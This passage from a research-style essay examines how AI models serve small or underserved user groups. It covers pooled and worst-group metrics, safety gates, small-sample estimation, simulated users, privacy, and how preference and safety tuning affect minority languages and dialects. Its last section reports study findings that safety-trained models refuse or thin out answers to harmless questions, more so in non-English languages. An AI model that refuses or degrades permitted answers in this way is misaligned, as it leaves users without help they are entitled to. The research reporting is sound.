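However, the pooled score can rise while the worst-served people get worse service. If model A improved to 0.96 for 400 of the small groups but fell to 0.30 for the other 100, its pooled score would rise from 0.80 to about 0.83. A developer would also be tempted to work on the easiest groups, or to define the tail so that it includes easy groups. The score is also hard to interpret, because it might combine grammar mistakes in Tagalog with wrong doses of medicine.

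Publishing a score for every group avoids the averaging, but people who use those scores to choose a model may be following chance results. *INCLUDE-2.0* ranks models by their average accuracy across 91 languages, with each language counted equally. Gemini 3.5 Flash came first with 79.7%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 77.5%. At least one other model beat it in 36 languages, but the difference was statistically significant in only eight.

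The pooled score is still worth reporting beside the overall average if developers fix the list of groups and their weights before testing. They should also publish the average over the worst-served fraction, which would have revealed model B's failures. Separate scores can then show which groups need more testing.

### A severe harm to a few people

Suppose a developer has time to fix only one of two faults. The first makes the model recommend a dangerous dose of medicine to 100 users in every million. The second adds a pointless paragraph to answers for 500,000 users in every million. If each affected user counts as one failure, the second fault looks 5,000 times as important as the first.

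Changing *t* does not solve this, because *t* adjusts a group's weight based only on its size, not on what happens to its members. A low *t* would give 100 people with a trivial complaint the same extra weight as 100 people with a serious one. The measure of service has to account for severity. But utility as Blasi and colleagues define it cannot fall below zero, so a dangerous answer counts as no worse than a useless one.

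A developer could allow negative scores and decide how many pointless paragraphs are as bad as one dangerous dose. If the number is above 5,000, the developer would fix the dose first. Most people would probably choose a far higher number for a dose that could kill, but they might disagree about an error that cost someone a month's housing benefit. Publishing the number would at least let people see and challenge the judgement.

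### People who belong to several groups

The global metric is simplest when everyone belongs to exactly one group. In practice, someone who speaks two languages or is both deaf and blind may be counted twice. Group scores can also hide poor results for people whose difficulties combine. Suppose 10% of users write in Tagalog, 10% are blind and 1% are both. If a model scores 0.90 for people with only one of these traits and 0.30 for people with both, it still scores 0.84 for each group.

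Li and colleagues designed their measure partly for this problem. In their example, a model predicts the right dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The model's errors varied much more between groups defined by both age and race than between groups defined by either one alone. Because their method searches for the worst-served people across all the recorded traits, nobody has to guess in advance which combination will cause trouble. But it can't find a problem linked to an unrecorded trait, and many users would rather not tell an AI company about a disability or an illness.

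### People who do not use the product

A developer can raise its average score by losing the users it serves badly. If a model scores 0.95 for 90 users and 0.40 for 10 others, the average is 0.895. If five of those 10 stop using it, the average rises to 0.92, although the model has not improved. The global metric avoids this when it uses total numbers of speakers, because people still count after they stop using a product.

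Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues (2025), in *Attention to Non-Adopters*, argue that developers rely too heavily on data from existing users. They cite a Pew survey in which 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT as of June 2025, a share that has probably fallen since. But of the 500 Americans they recruited through Prolific, where researchers pay people to complete online tasks, fewer than 5% had never used a chatbot. Developers often hire people from such sites to compare AI models' answers, so preference data may contain very few judgments from non-users.

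Non-users also seem to want different things. Zhou and colleagues interviewed 23 people who rarely or never used chatbots (here called non-users) and surveyed 230 people, 136 of them non-users. Non-users were more than four times as likely as regular users to put physical tasks among their three most important, and 60% more likely to choose caring for others. Some interviewees wanted to use a chatbot but had nobody to show them how. One had left a nursing degree partly because of discomfort with computers.

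Zhou and colleagues suggest giving non-users' judgments more weight. To make 5% of a sample represent 66% of the population, each non-user's judgment would have to count about 37 times as much as a user's. In a sample of 500, about 25 people would then carry two-thirds of the weight, so their personal tastes could decide the result. Reweighting also cannot supply requests that non-users never made. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend building new tests from interviews. One example is a person who has surgery in a week and needs to change their daily routine until then. The test would measure both whether the facts were right and whether the person understood their situation better afterwards.

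Their sample was small, American and English-speaking, and everyone in it could get online. Evidence from other countries suggests that language matters too. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, analysed 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from 2024. People rarely used a language other than English unless models scored at least about 65 in it on a knowledge test. African languages were almost entirely absent, and the five with test results averaged 41.3. The study can't show that poor performance kept people away, and models have improved since then. But it suggests that weighting languages by current use would give the least weight to those that models handle worst.

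Some people don't use AI because they can't get online, which a better product wouldn't fix. According to *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025), 12% of Zambians used AI, compared with 34% of those with internet access. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025) tried to separate the causes of non-use by adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age. It found that countries where low-resource languages are common had about 20% fewer AI users than otherwise expected. Other people don't want to use AI, and low use among them is not a failure. A developer could therefore report one score for current users and another for everyone who could use the product and might want to, though it would need surveys to estimate the second.

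### Safety thresholds that no average can offset

All the averages above let good results for some people make up for bad results for others. *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation* (Hussein, 2026) proposes "non-compensatory safety gates" for voice assistants in healthcare. A product that failed a gate could not make up for it with good results elsewhere. Before testing, developers would state what the assistant is for and which failures are critical. Clinicians would judge whether those failures occurred. In Hussein's hypothetical example, missing one warning sign could prevent the release of an assistant that checks on Somali-speaking patients after surgery, however well it performed on average.

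Hussein calls this an untested conceptual proposal and sets no universal numerical thresholds. Evaluators who use it don't have to decide how many minor conveniences would justify a missed infection. It also protects small groups, because a critical failure counts even if it affects very few people.

The main objection to requiring every group to pass is that with enough groups, at least one will almost always fail. Suppose a model is good enough for all 500 small groups, but each has a 1% chance of failing its test by chance. The probability that all 500 pass is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Retesting the groups that fail would remove most of these false alarms, but a model could also actually be unsafe for one group and valuable to the other 499. Blocking it entirely would take a useful service away from many people, some of whom may have no good alternative.

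This objection is much stronger against a rule that every group must reach some minimum average than against gates for particular uses. If the assistant failed in Somali, a hospital could stop using it to monitor Somali-speaking patients after surgery but still let them use it to book appointments. Even this could leave patients worse off if the hospital has no Somali-speaking nurse to take over, so the decision should depend on what patients would get instead. It therefore makes sense to reserve gates for severe failures in specific uses, and to judge ordinary quality by averages and the worst-served fraction.

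Gates also need a rule for groups that nobody has tested. If untested groups counted as failures, speakers of most languages would lose access to the service. If they counted as passes, the gates would protect only the groups that have tests.

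## Estimating performance from few test cases

Worst-group scores and safety gates work only if testers can measure a model's performance for small groups, which takes more test cases than most benchmarks contain. If a group makes up 0.1% of users and testers sample conversations at random, they need about 100,000 conversations to get 100 from that group.

If a model answers 100 test cases without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. For a model that fails at rate *p*, the chance of *n* good answers in a row is (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5% only once *p* exceeds about 3/n. To show with 95% confidence that a dangerous error affects fewer than one user in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 answers without a failure.

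Measuring ordinary accuracy also takes many test items. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where *p* is now the accuracy. At 70% accuracy, a margin of five points takes about 320 items, so measuring 500 groups separately would take 160,000. A pooled tail score needs far fewer, since 400 items drawn from across the groups give a margin of about 4.5 points. But some groups would then have no items, and the score could not show which groups the model fails.

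Some organisations don't publish results for small groups. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (Yavuz and Kaplan, 2026) describes how the organisers of the main national school test in the United States withhold a group's average if fewer than 62 of its students took part. In some years, this rule has left more than 40 states without a score for American Indian and Alaska Native students.

### Sampling small groups on purpose

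Testers can instead grade a larger share of the conversations from a small group, then correct for this when they calculate the overall score. Suppose a log holds a million conversations, 1,000 of them in a rare language. Testers grade 200 of these and 1,000 of the rest, and find 60 failures in the first set and 50 in the second. The model's estimated failure rate in the rare language is 30%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points.

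The raw failure rate across both sets is 110 out of 1,200, or 9.2%, which is far too high because the rare language is overrepresented. Testers correct this by weighting each graded conversation by the number of conversations it represents. Each one in the rare language represents five and each of the others represents 999, so the overall rate is (60 × 5 + 50 × 999) / 1,000,000, or 5.0%.

The correction works only if testers know how likely each conversation was to enter the sample. They don't know this when the sample consists of complaints or of conversations that caught a reviewer's attention. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) simulated this problem with conversations that users had rated themselves. They made responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to enter the sample, then analysed the sample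 as if it were random. Collecting more ratings narrowed the margins of error around the estimate but did not remove the bias, so the margins contained the true value less often.

Testers also have to find the small group. They can tell a conversation's language from its text, but usually not whether the user has a disability. A classifier for rare users will also raise many false alarms, as classifiers for mental-health emergencies do.

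Testers with only a few human grades can get a better estimate by combining them with automatic grades. In prediction-powered inference, an AI judge grades every answer and people also grade a random sample. Testers then correct the judge's average by adding the average difference between the human and AI grades on that sample (human minus AI). For example, if the judge approves 80% of all answers, but its approval rate on the sample is ten points higher than the human graders' rate, the estimate is 70%.

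A poor judge can make the estimate worse. Kawano and colleagues tried to predict which questions the model Phi-4 would get right in 34 types of task. With about 27 graded questions per type and no predictions, the typical error was 8.2 points. Using one older model's answers as predictions raised the error to about 10.5 points. Using the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly lowered it to 7.4. Giving less weight to weak predictions avoided the increase in error. This matters for low-resource languages, where AI judges may be unreliable.

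### Borrowing from similar groups

A hierarchical model assumes that similar groups tend to have similar scores, and uses the others to steady the estimate for each one. In its simplest form, it takes a weighted average:

estimate = w × group's own score + (1 − w) × score predicted from similar groups

w = variance between groups / (variance between groups + sampling variance)

The sampling variance measures how much a group's score could vary by chance, and it shrinks as testers add items. Suppose similar groups average 70%, with a standard deviation of five points between them, and one group scores 40%. The table shows how the estimate for that group depends on how many test items it has.

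| Items | Weight on the group's own score | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.19 | 64% |
| 100 | 0.54 | 54% |
| 400 | 0.83 | 45% |

With only 20 items, the statistical model attributes most of the low score to chance. This is often right. If all 500 groups had a true accuracy of 70%, on average two or three would still score eight or fewer out of 20. But if the AI model really fails this group, an estimate of 64% hides the failure.

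How much a hierarchical model helps depends on what testers know about the groups. In the Phi-4 test, pulling the 34 scores towards a common average barely improved them. The typical error fell from 8.2 to 5.9 points only when Kawano and colleagues also used how difficult the questions were for earlier models and which of five benchmarks each task type belonged to. Without that information, testers would need nearly twice as many graded questions for the same improvement. For languages, useful information might include the script, the language family and the amount of web text. *DEPART* (2026) fits a hierarchical model to results in many languages, partly because many of its combinations of language and benchmark had only one result.

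Yavuz and Kaplan show that a hierarchical model can greatly overstate the certainty of its estimates. They simulated a school mathematics test in which every group's true average was known, and estimated averages for racial groups with fewer than 62 students in a state. The standard model's 95% intervals contained the true average 72% of the time when the states were similar and 50% of the time when they differed.

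Yavuz and Kaplan's alternative lets the amount of borrowing vary between characteristics, such as race and parental education. Its intervals contained the true value 93% of the time in both conditions, but its estimates were off by an average of about 11 points on the test's 0 to 500 scale, compared with five to seven for the standard model. The standard model therefore gives better estimates, but its intervals are a poor basis for declaring a group safe.

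Hierarchical models are not always overconfident: in the Phi-4 test, their intervals contained the true score about as often as they should have. Kawano and colleagues also offer a way to check a hierarchical model without knowing the true scores. Testers hold back part of the sample, estimate each group's score from the rest, compare that estimate with the group's score in the held-back part, and correct for chance variation in the held-back part. In one trial, this check ranked seven methods in the same order as their actual errors. However, it measures the average error over all groups, so a method could pass even if its estimates hide the AI's failure on one group.

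Testing in two stages reduces this risk. Suppose testers test a model on 20 items for each of 500 groups, then retest it on 320 new items for every group where it gets ten or fewer right. If the model's true accuracy is 70% for 495 groups and 40% for the other five, the first stage will flag about 24 of the 495 and four of the five. The two stages take about 19,000 items in total, whereas testing every group on 320 items would take 160,000. The first stage would still miss roughly one in eight groups with 40% accuracy, and 20 items are far too few to detect a rare but dangerous error.

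### People in overlapping groups

Combinations of traits shrink groups quickly. In a sample of 5,000 hospital patients with diabetes, 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and only six were Hispanic women over 80. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, used this sample to test a method that borrows from groups with a trait in common. It estimates a group's score by adding up several parts:

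group's score = baseline + effect of sex + effect of age + effect of race + extra effect of this exact combination

The estimate for the six women can then draw on results for other women, other people over 80 and other Hispanic patients. The method penalises large effects, so it includes an extra effect for the combination only if the data support it strongly enough. Without a penalty it would return each group's raw score, and raising the penalty moves the estimates closer together until every group has the same score.

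Herlihy and colleagues drew repeated samples from about 74,000 hospital admissions so they could compare their estimates with the true values. Their method was much more accurate than scoring each group separately when groups had 25 or fewer patients, although simpler methods that pull every score towards the average did about as well. Its main advantage over those simpler methods was reliable margins of error, which were up to 20% narrower than those from separate scoring. But the margins were too wide to show whether groups differed on one important measure, the share of patients in need of extra care whom the system missed. The researchers rightly warn that the lack of a clear difference is not evidence of equal treatment.

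The extra effect of a combination is also the hardest part to estimate. In the earlier example, a model scored 0.90 for people who are blind or write in Tagalog but only one of these, and 0.30 for people who are blind and write in Tagalog. If it scores 0.95 for everyone else, adding the separate effects predicts 0.85 for people with both traits, which is 0.55 too high. Measuring this gap requires test cases from these users, and with very few cases the penalty may remove most of the gap from the estimate.

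Organisations that use the same AI model could also pool their test results. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) presents a method in which each organisation shares only its group averages and counts, not its underlying data. Adding results from even one other organisation made the estimates more accurate. For example, several hospitals with a few deaf patients each could estimate the model's performance for those patients better together than alone, provided the model performs similarly in all of them.

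### How much has nobody seen?

All these methods estimate scores only for groups that testers have already thought of. Testers can estimate how much they have missed by counting the situations that appear only once in a log of conversations. If 600 of 10,000 conversations each concern a situation seen nowhere else in the log, about 6% of future conversations will concern situations not in the log.

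To see why, imagine setting aside one of the 10,000 conversations at random and looking for its situation among the other 9,999. The search fails only if the situation appeared once, which happens 6% of the time. A new conversation is in almost the same position, so the chance that its situation is missing from the 10,000 is also about 6%. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Alan Turing developed this method, now known as Good–Turing estimation, while working to break the German Enigma code, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

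Kalai and colleagues cite a mathematical guarantee of the estimate's accuracy. With 10,000 conversations and 95% confidence, the estimate is within about five percentage points of the true value, so the unseen share would be between 1% and 11%. The guarantee covers the worst case, and the error is usually much smaller.

The result depends heavily on what counts as one situation. A log will contain many questions about renting, but perhaps only one about a deposit in Wyoming. If testers treated every conversation as unique, they would estimate that 100% of future traffic is new. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) measured a similar effect in data from wearable motion sensors. The share of poorly covered situations rose when they divided the data into 78 combinations of activity, sensor angle and intensity instead of 14 activities. With still finer divisions, about 95%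 of the data fell into situations with fewer than five examples.

Testers should define what counts as a distinct situation before they count, and separate two situations only if the difference would change a good answer. They can then calculate how much the unseen situations could affect overall accuracy. If a model is 90% accurate on the situations testers have seen, and those make up 94% of traffic, its overall accuracy must be between 84.6% and 90.6%, because it could get anywhere from none to all of the remaining 6% right. The method does not identify the missing situations, and it covers only people who already use the product.

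### Finding what benchmarks leave out

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing subjects by examining an AI model's internal activity. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity down into thousands of features. Each feature ideally corresponds to one concept, such as palindromes or cooking times, and another AI model labels it.

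The researchers ran ten benchmarks through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, and measured how strongly each concept was active. A concept's coverage is its activity relative to that of the average concept. To score the model on a concept, they averaged the model's results on the test items, giving more weight to items in which the concept was more active.

The ten benchmarks covered concepts very unevenly. Discussion of English Premier League football was among the best-covered concepts, while 314 concepts, about 1% of the total, did not appear in any benchmark. One of the missing concepts was the assistant explaining why it needs more information, as it should for a tenant who has not named a location. Another was regulatory classification and compliance. The model scored worst on concepts such as politely refusing inappropriate requests and describing periods of time.

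These results were stable when Bohacek and colleagues repeatedly dropped a random fifth of the test items, and a different model's autoencoder produced similar themes. But a low score may only mean that a concept tends to appear in hard questions. The method also cannot detect concepts that the model lacks, which is a bigger problem for tail users. If a model has never learned about a Fijian custom, it has no feature for that custom, so the method will not show that benchmarks omit it.

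### Estimating rare failures

Some failures are so rare that random test prompts hardly ever produce them. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) present RARETRAP, a method that estimates the frequency of such failures in stages. They tested it on runaway responses of 20,000 tokens or more and on responses that repeat themselves endlessly.

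RARETRAP first defines how likely every possible prompt is by drawing random numbers and converting them into short strings of text, using the vocabulary of a small language model. It sends 1,000 of these prompts to the model under test and keeps the 10% with the longest responses. It then makes small random changes to those prompts, accepting a change only if the response is still long enough to meet the cut-off for that 10%, until it has 1,000 prompts again. Repeating this process leads to longer and longer responses.

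The method multiplies the shares kept at each stage to get the final probability. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the method kept the top 10% three times, and 33.5% of the last set reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 prompts. Ordinary random testing with the same number of prompts would have produced about one such response.

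Using the same source of prompts, Eshra and colleagues estimated that the rate of runaway responses was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and ranged from 0.13% to 100% across ten open-weight models. Their estimates agreed with ordinary random testing in the four cases they compared, but they did not check the lowest rates this way.

Changing the source of the prompts could change an estimate by a factor of up to about 100. One Nvidia model produced runaway responses to 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but to only 0.93% of those built from another model's. Neither figure describes ordinary use, because the prompts are strings of tokens that users are unlikely to write. A safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts sent to Claude. Eshra and colleagues state that their results are "not estimates of deployment prevalence".

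The same problem would remain with realistic prompts, because the overall failure rate would still depend on how many of them are difficult, as it does in OpenAI's tests on hard conversations. That rate means little unless testers also state whose requests it covers. Similarly, the findings on missing concepts depend on the choice of benchmarks and the autoencoder's training text.

Developers also want to see what rare failures look like, but typical examples are hard to collect efficiently. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) sampled 50 million responses from a small model for each of 20 prompts, enough to study behaviours as rare as one in 100,000. It then tested quicker ways to produce the same behaviours. Instructing the model to misbehave was easy, but the results differed from its natural failures. Training it on real examples worked better, but required finding those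 examples first.

### Simulated users and machine-written tests

Developers who lack real cases can ask an AI model to invent them, as Bohacek and colleagues suggest for concepts that benchmarks miss. AI models can also play the user in a longer conversation. However, the models may imitate a stereotype of the user's group.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared simulated answers with those of real people in large surveys. In the US data, political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real people, but 60–69% among simulated ones. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% and up to 67%. Simulated people's attitudes are therefore far easier to predict from their politics than real people's, so tests built from simulated users would leave out much of the variety within a group.

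Caricature may be worse for some groups than for others. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) asked models to describe themselves as members of various groups. The descriptions of Middle Eastern and Hispanic people used more words that set the group apart and were less varied. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025) describes a tool built to detect stereotypes in machine-written profiles of people with Down syndrome. Caregivers and specialists assessed the tool. Stereotypes arose in the interface design as well as in the text.

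Testing with simulated users can also produce the wrong score. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who used an AI agent for retail customer service. The simulations underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate for speakers of African American Language and Indian English. Real speakers of African American Language also completed fewer tasks than speakers of mainstream English, and the gap widened with age.

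Some evidence supports simulation. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites an earlier study in which simulated users ranked AI assistants at mathematics tutoring and document writing in much the same order as people did. But both tasks are narrow, and a correct ranking of assistants does not show how often any of them fails a particular group.

Simulated users are therefore better for finding faults than for measuring how common they are. If an invented request leads to a dangerous answer, a member of the group can judge whether a real person might write something similar, and the developer can fix the fault without knowing its frequency. To estimate a failure rate, testers need some real cases from the group, to measure it directly and to check how far off the simulation is.

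### The privacy cost of small groups

To score a group separately, someone usually has to record who belongs to it. This is a serious drawback when the label is an illness or a disability. A list of users with schizophrenia could do great harm if it leaked, even if the developer had compiled it only to improve its service to them.

Published results can also reveal private information about individuals, like the three employees with the same rare condition in the earlier example. Withholding results for small groups does not always prevent this. Suppose a hospital withholds its result for the six Hispanic women over 80 in the sample of diabetes patients. If it publishes one figure for all 620 women over 80 and another for the 614 who are not Hispanic, a reader can work out the missing result by subtraction.

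Khodak and colleagues propose sharing averages instead of records. This keeps most personal data within each organisation, but an average over six people can still reveal a lot about them. Hierarchical estimates reveal less about any one person because they mix in results from other groups, but they don't guarantee privacy.

Developers can avoid some of these risks by labelling test cases instead of users. A patients' organisation could write questions about living with a rare disease, and a developer could score the model's answers without knowing which of its users have the disease. The organisation could also ask its members to try the model and give the developer only their combined results. Neither approach shows how often real users encounter a failure, but for very small groups that figure may not be worth the surveillance needed to obtain it.

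## Whether tuning to typical users harms the rest

The claim that tuning a model to typical users harms tail users can mean three things. Tuning might improve typical users' answers while making tail users' answers worse, leaving them unchanged, or improving them by less. All three widen the gap between the groups, so telling them apart requires testing the model before tuning as well as after.

A base model, which has only been pretrained, tends to continue a user's text instead of answering it, so almost any tuning makes it more useful to nearly everyone. A fairer test of whether tuning to typical users harms others may be to compare the tuned model with the same base model tuned on a broader range of people. Suppose tuning to typical users raises the share of useful answers for a group from 30% to 40%, but broader data would have raised it to 60%. The group is better off than with the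 base model, but worse off than it would have been with the broader data.

### The argument from pooling

The reason to expect harm rests on four premises:

- Preference data come mostly from typical users.
- Developers train one reward model on everyone's judgments together.
- Tail users want or need a different answer from the one that typical users prefer.
- The request does not show which kind of user is asking.

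Suppose that 90% of the people judging two answers prefer A to B with probability 0.8, and the other 10% prefer A with probability 0.1. A randomly chosen comparison favours A with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. Under the usual formula, the reward model scores A higher than B by ln(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99. Trained on the minority's choices alone, it would score B higher by about 2.20. Tuning makes the main model more likely to answer with A, even though the minority prefer B nine times out of ten.

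Tuning on the same pooled judgments can leave the minority worse off, about the same, or better off, depending on the untuned model. If that model gave A and B equally often, the minority used to get B, the answer they prefer, half the time and now hardly ever do. If it nearly always gave A, tuning changes little for them. If it mostly produced rambling text, even their second choice is an improvement.

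Undersampling the minority has little effect here. If the minority supplied only 2% of the judgments instead of 10%, the pool would favour A with probability 0.79 instead of 0.73, so A would win either way. The minority would have to supply about 43% of the judgments to reverse the result. Proportionate data would therefore not help them, and Treviranus makes a similar argument about disabled people.

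Some of the premises are better supported than others. There is good evidence that the data are skewed. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) looked for 1,813 pairs of matching American and British forms in 21 public datasets that developers use after pretraining. American forms made up 76% of the 28.9 million occurrences, and 81% in the datasets on preferences and safety. However, American spellings also made up 73% to 87% in the six pretraining collections they checked, so the tuning data continue an existing imbalance.

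Users in rare situations often want the same qualities in an answer as typical users do. Someone asking about a rare disease wants the facts to be right, so judges who reward accuracy help that person too. Conflicts are more likely over what to include, how long an answer should be, and what to assume about the user. For example, a sighted judge might reward a detailed description of a photograph that a blind user would find tedious to listen to.

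### What pooled preferences measure

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out mathematically what a reward model learns from pooled judgments. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's judgment but that the reward model does not see, such as the person's income. They proved that, with enough data, the reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count:

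Borda count of an answer = average probability that a judge prefers it to another answer

With only two answers, the one that wins more comparisons has the higher count.

Ranking answers by users' preferences can differ greatly from ranking them by average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Its developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. Most customers come from richer families and would prefer to see something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often.

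Suppose that 80% of customers are richer and each loses one unit of benefit by reading a paragraph that doesn't apply to them, while the other 20% each gain 50 units from it. Including the paragraph brings an average benefit of 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2 units per customer. But 80% of the comparisons favor the answer without the paragraph, so the reward model scores that answer higher.

Collecting more comparisons would not solve this, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much is at stake. If the low-income students gained only two units each, the average benefit would be −0.4 and leaving the paragraph out would be right, but everyone would still vote the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank answers by average benefit from such comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Developers who score models by counting failures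 have the same problem, since a dangerous dose and a pointless paragraph each count as one failure.

Pooling does not always go wrong. The same paper shows that the two rankings agree if people differ only by random variation that is similar for every answer. They can diverge when a few people care much more than others about particular answers. Ranking by average benefit would not always be better, because a few people with extreme preferences could decide the result, which the researchers warn could be dangerous. If two groups need different answers, any rule that picks a single answer will fail one of them.

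Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the effect of pooling in real preference data. They used a public dataset in which people had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, without labels showing which criterion applied. They then tested the models on pairs of replies to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The harmlessness model scored the harmful reply higher in 3.7% of pairs, the helpfulness model in 52.4%, and the pooled model in 25.1%. On ordinary requests, the pooled model picked the more helpful reply slightly less often than the helpfulness model did (68.2% against 72.6%). The dataset mixes two criteria rather than two groups of people, but the problem is the same in both cases, because the reward model has no information about why the judgments disagree.

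### When the request reveals the need

The pooling argument fails when the request shows what the user needs. A reward model scores an answer together with the request, so it can learn that B is better when a user mentions a screen reader and that A is better otherwise. If the minority in the earlier example always stated their need, and people with the same need judged the answers, their comparisons would favour B nine times out of ten. Tuning could then move the model towards B for the minority without changing anyone else's answers.

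The problem in that case is scarce data. Suppose one in 500 requests mentions a screen reader. A set of 100,000 comparisons would contain about 200 such requests, spread across recipes, travel plans, tax forms and other topics. With so few examples, the reward model might not learn what screen-reader users need, and judges who don't use screen readers might choose the wrong answer anyway.

Language is the clearest example, because a request in Amharic shows that the user reads Amharic. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) tested ways of training models as language tutors in ten low-resource languages. Supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on example answers, brought large improvements in all ten. Preference tuning with DPO often did worse on its own than supervised fine-tuning did. Without fine-tuning, the model's answers were so poor that it had trouble learning from comparisons between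 them. These users needed more material in their languages, and a fairer way of combining preferences would have helped them little.

Many other needs are visible only some of the time. Patients can name their disease only once they have a diagnosis. A tenant may not think to mention the state they live in, and a blind user may prefer not to say they are blind. For needs that stay hidden, collecting more comparisons from the same mix of people would only measure the majority's preference more precisely.

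### Models before and after tuning

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) tested the effects of tuning in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* by comparing four open chat models with their base models, Llama 2 and Mistral. For three of the four, they could also test the version that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not preference tuning.

One dialect test used transcripts of a game in which one person describes a secret word and another guesses it. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English, and the model had to work out the word from their conversation. Before tuning, Llama 2 got about 5% of the words right and Mistral about 8%, with a gap of about one percentage point between dialects. After tuning, the gap was as large as 17.1 points.

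In the clearest cases, supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy for all three varieties of English. One version of Mistral gained 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian English and 15.2 for Indian English. Another version gained 36.3, 27.9 and 20.3 points, respectively. These results support the claim that tuning helps some users less than others, but not that it makes them worse off.

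The equal scores before tuning are also weaker evidence of equal treatment than they seem, because a model that fails more than nine times out of ten has little room to show a gap. The base models may already have been better at American English, but their scores would not have shown it until they had learned to follow instructions. Yi, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, is also an exception to the pattern. It gained 7.4 points in Indian English, 4.0 in American and 2.4 in Nigerian.

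Preference tuning itself had little effect in this test. It significantly improved the Zephyr model's results in American English, but the changes in the Starling model were not significant. This is consistent with Yang's finding that reward models favour African American Language (AAL) on some tasks and mainstream English on others. Three of the four chat models had learned from GPT-4's preferences, so they were not tuned directly to typical users.

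The results for nine languages were more encouraging. On a reading comprehension test, performance improved in most languages and got significantly worse in none. On a second test, in which models had to find the answer to a question in a short passage, two of the chat models improved in most languages, but Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine. All four models did worse in Bengali, by 0.8% to 12.7%.

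The training data largely explain this. About 13% of the supervised fine-tuning data for Tülu, one of the models that improved, was in languages other than English, although its developers had meant to train it on English. Zephyr's data were 99.9% English. Tülu's data had only 71 Bengali examples out of about 1.3 million, and Zephyr's had none. The fall in Bengali is a harm, at least on this test, but hidden needs can't have caused it, because every question was visibly in Bengali.

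Ryan and colleagues also found that a biased reward model need not produce a biased chatbot. They gave Starling's reward model 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag, and compared its scores for different answers. It ranked the United States above all but one of the other 180 countries, and its ranking of the countries in a 2017 poll of Americans was very close to the poll's. But the chatbot tuned with this reward model ranked countries much as its base model did. The researchers suggest that questions like these hardly came up during preference tuning, so the reward model had no chance to change the answers. Preference tuning may leave answers about many rare subjects largely unchanged for the same reason.

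However, tuning moved all the chat models' answers to survey questions about politics, religion and similar topics closer to American views, relative to the views of people in Jordan, China and Nigeria. This matters to someone who wants advice that fits local values, but it does not show that the models give Nigerians less accurate information.

### Newer comparisons

Later studies followed newer models through training but measured different things. Kou and colleagues tested ten open model lineages at each stage their developers had released, using their scale for how closely replies match the user's variety of English. In OLMo-2-7B, the score for British spelling fell from 0.171 in the base model to 0.120 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.058 after DPO. For AAL, it fell from 0.022 to nearly zero. British users lost more of this matching than AAL speakers did because the base model hardly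 matched AAL.

The DPO step still treated the varieties differently. Kou and colleagues took pairs of replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in standard English, and calculated how much DPO had changed the probability of each. After they adjusted for length and for how likely each reply had been beforehand, DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAL and Singlish in all ten lineages, by an average of about 2% per token. They chose this test after registering their original plan. The planned analysis found a difference in the same direction in nine lineages, but it was statistically clear in only two. Since many AAL speakers prefer replies in mainstream English, a model that matches their dialect less is not necessarily serving them worse.

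In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) looked for outright harm from one kind of tuning, safety training. They compared four open-weight models with altered versions in which they had largely undone this training. Both versions of each model answered harmless questions that sound risky, 300 in each of six languages, and GPT-5-mini chose the more helpful answer. They measured how much the training reduced helpfulness by the share of comparisons that the altered version won.

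Safety training generally reduced helpfulness more in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai than in English. In most of these cases, it also did less to prevent harmful answers. Outright refusals explained most of the lost helpfulness on the hardest set of questions but little of it on the other two sets. On those two, the safety-trained models answered but tended to give less practical detail or cover less of the subject, which a test that counted only refusals would have missed.

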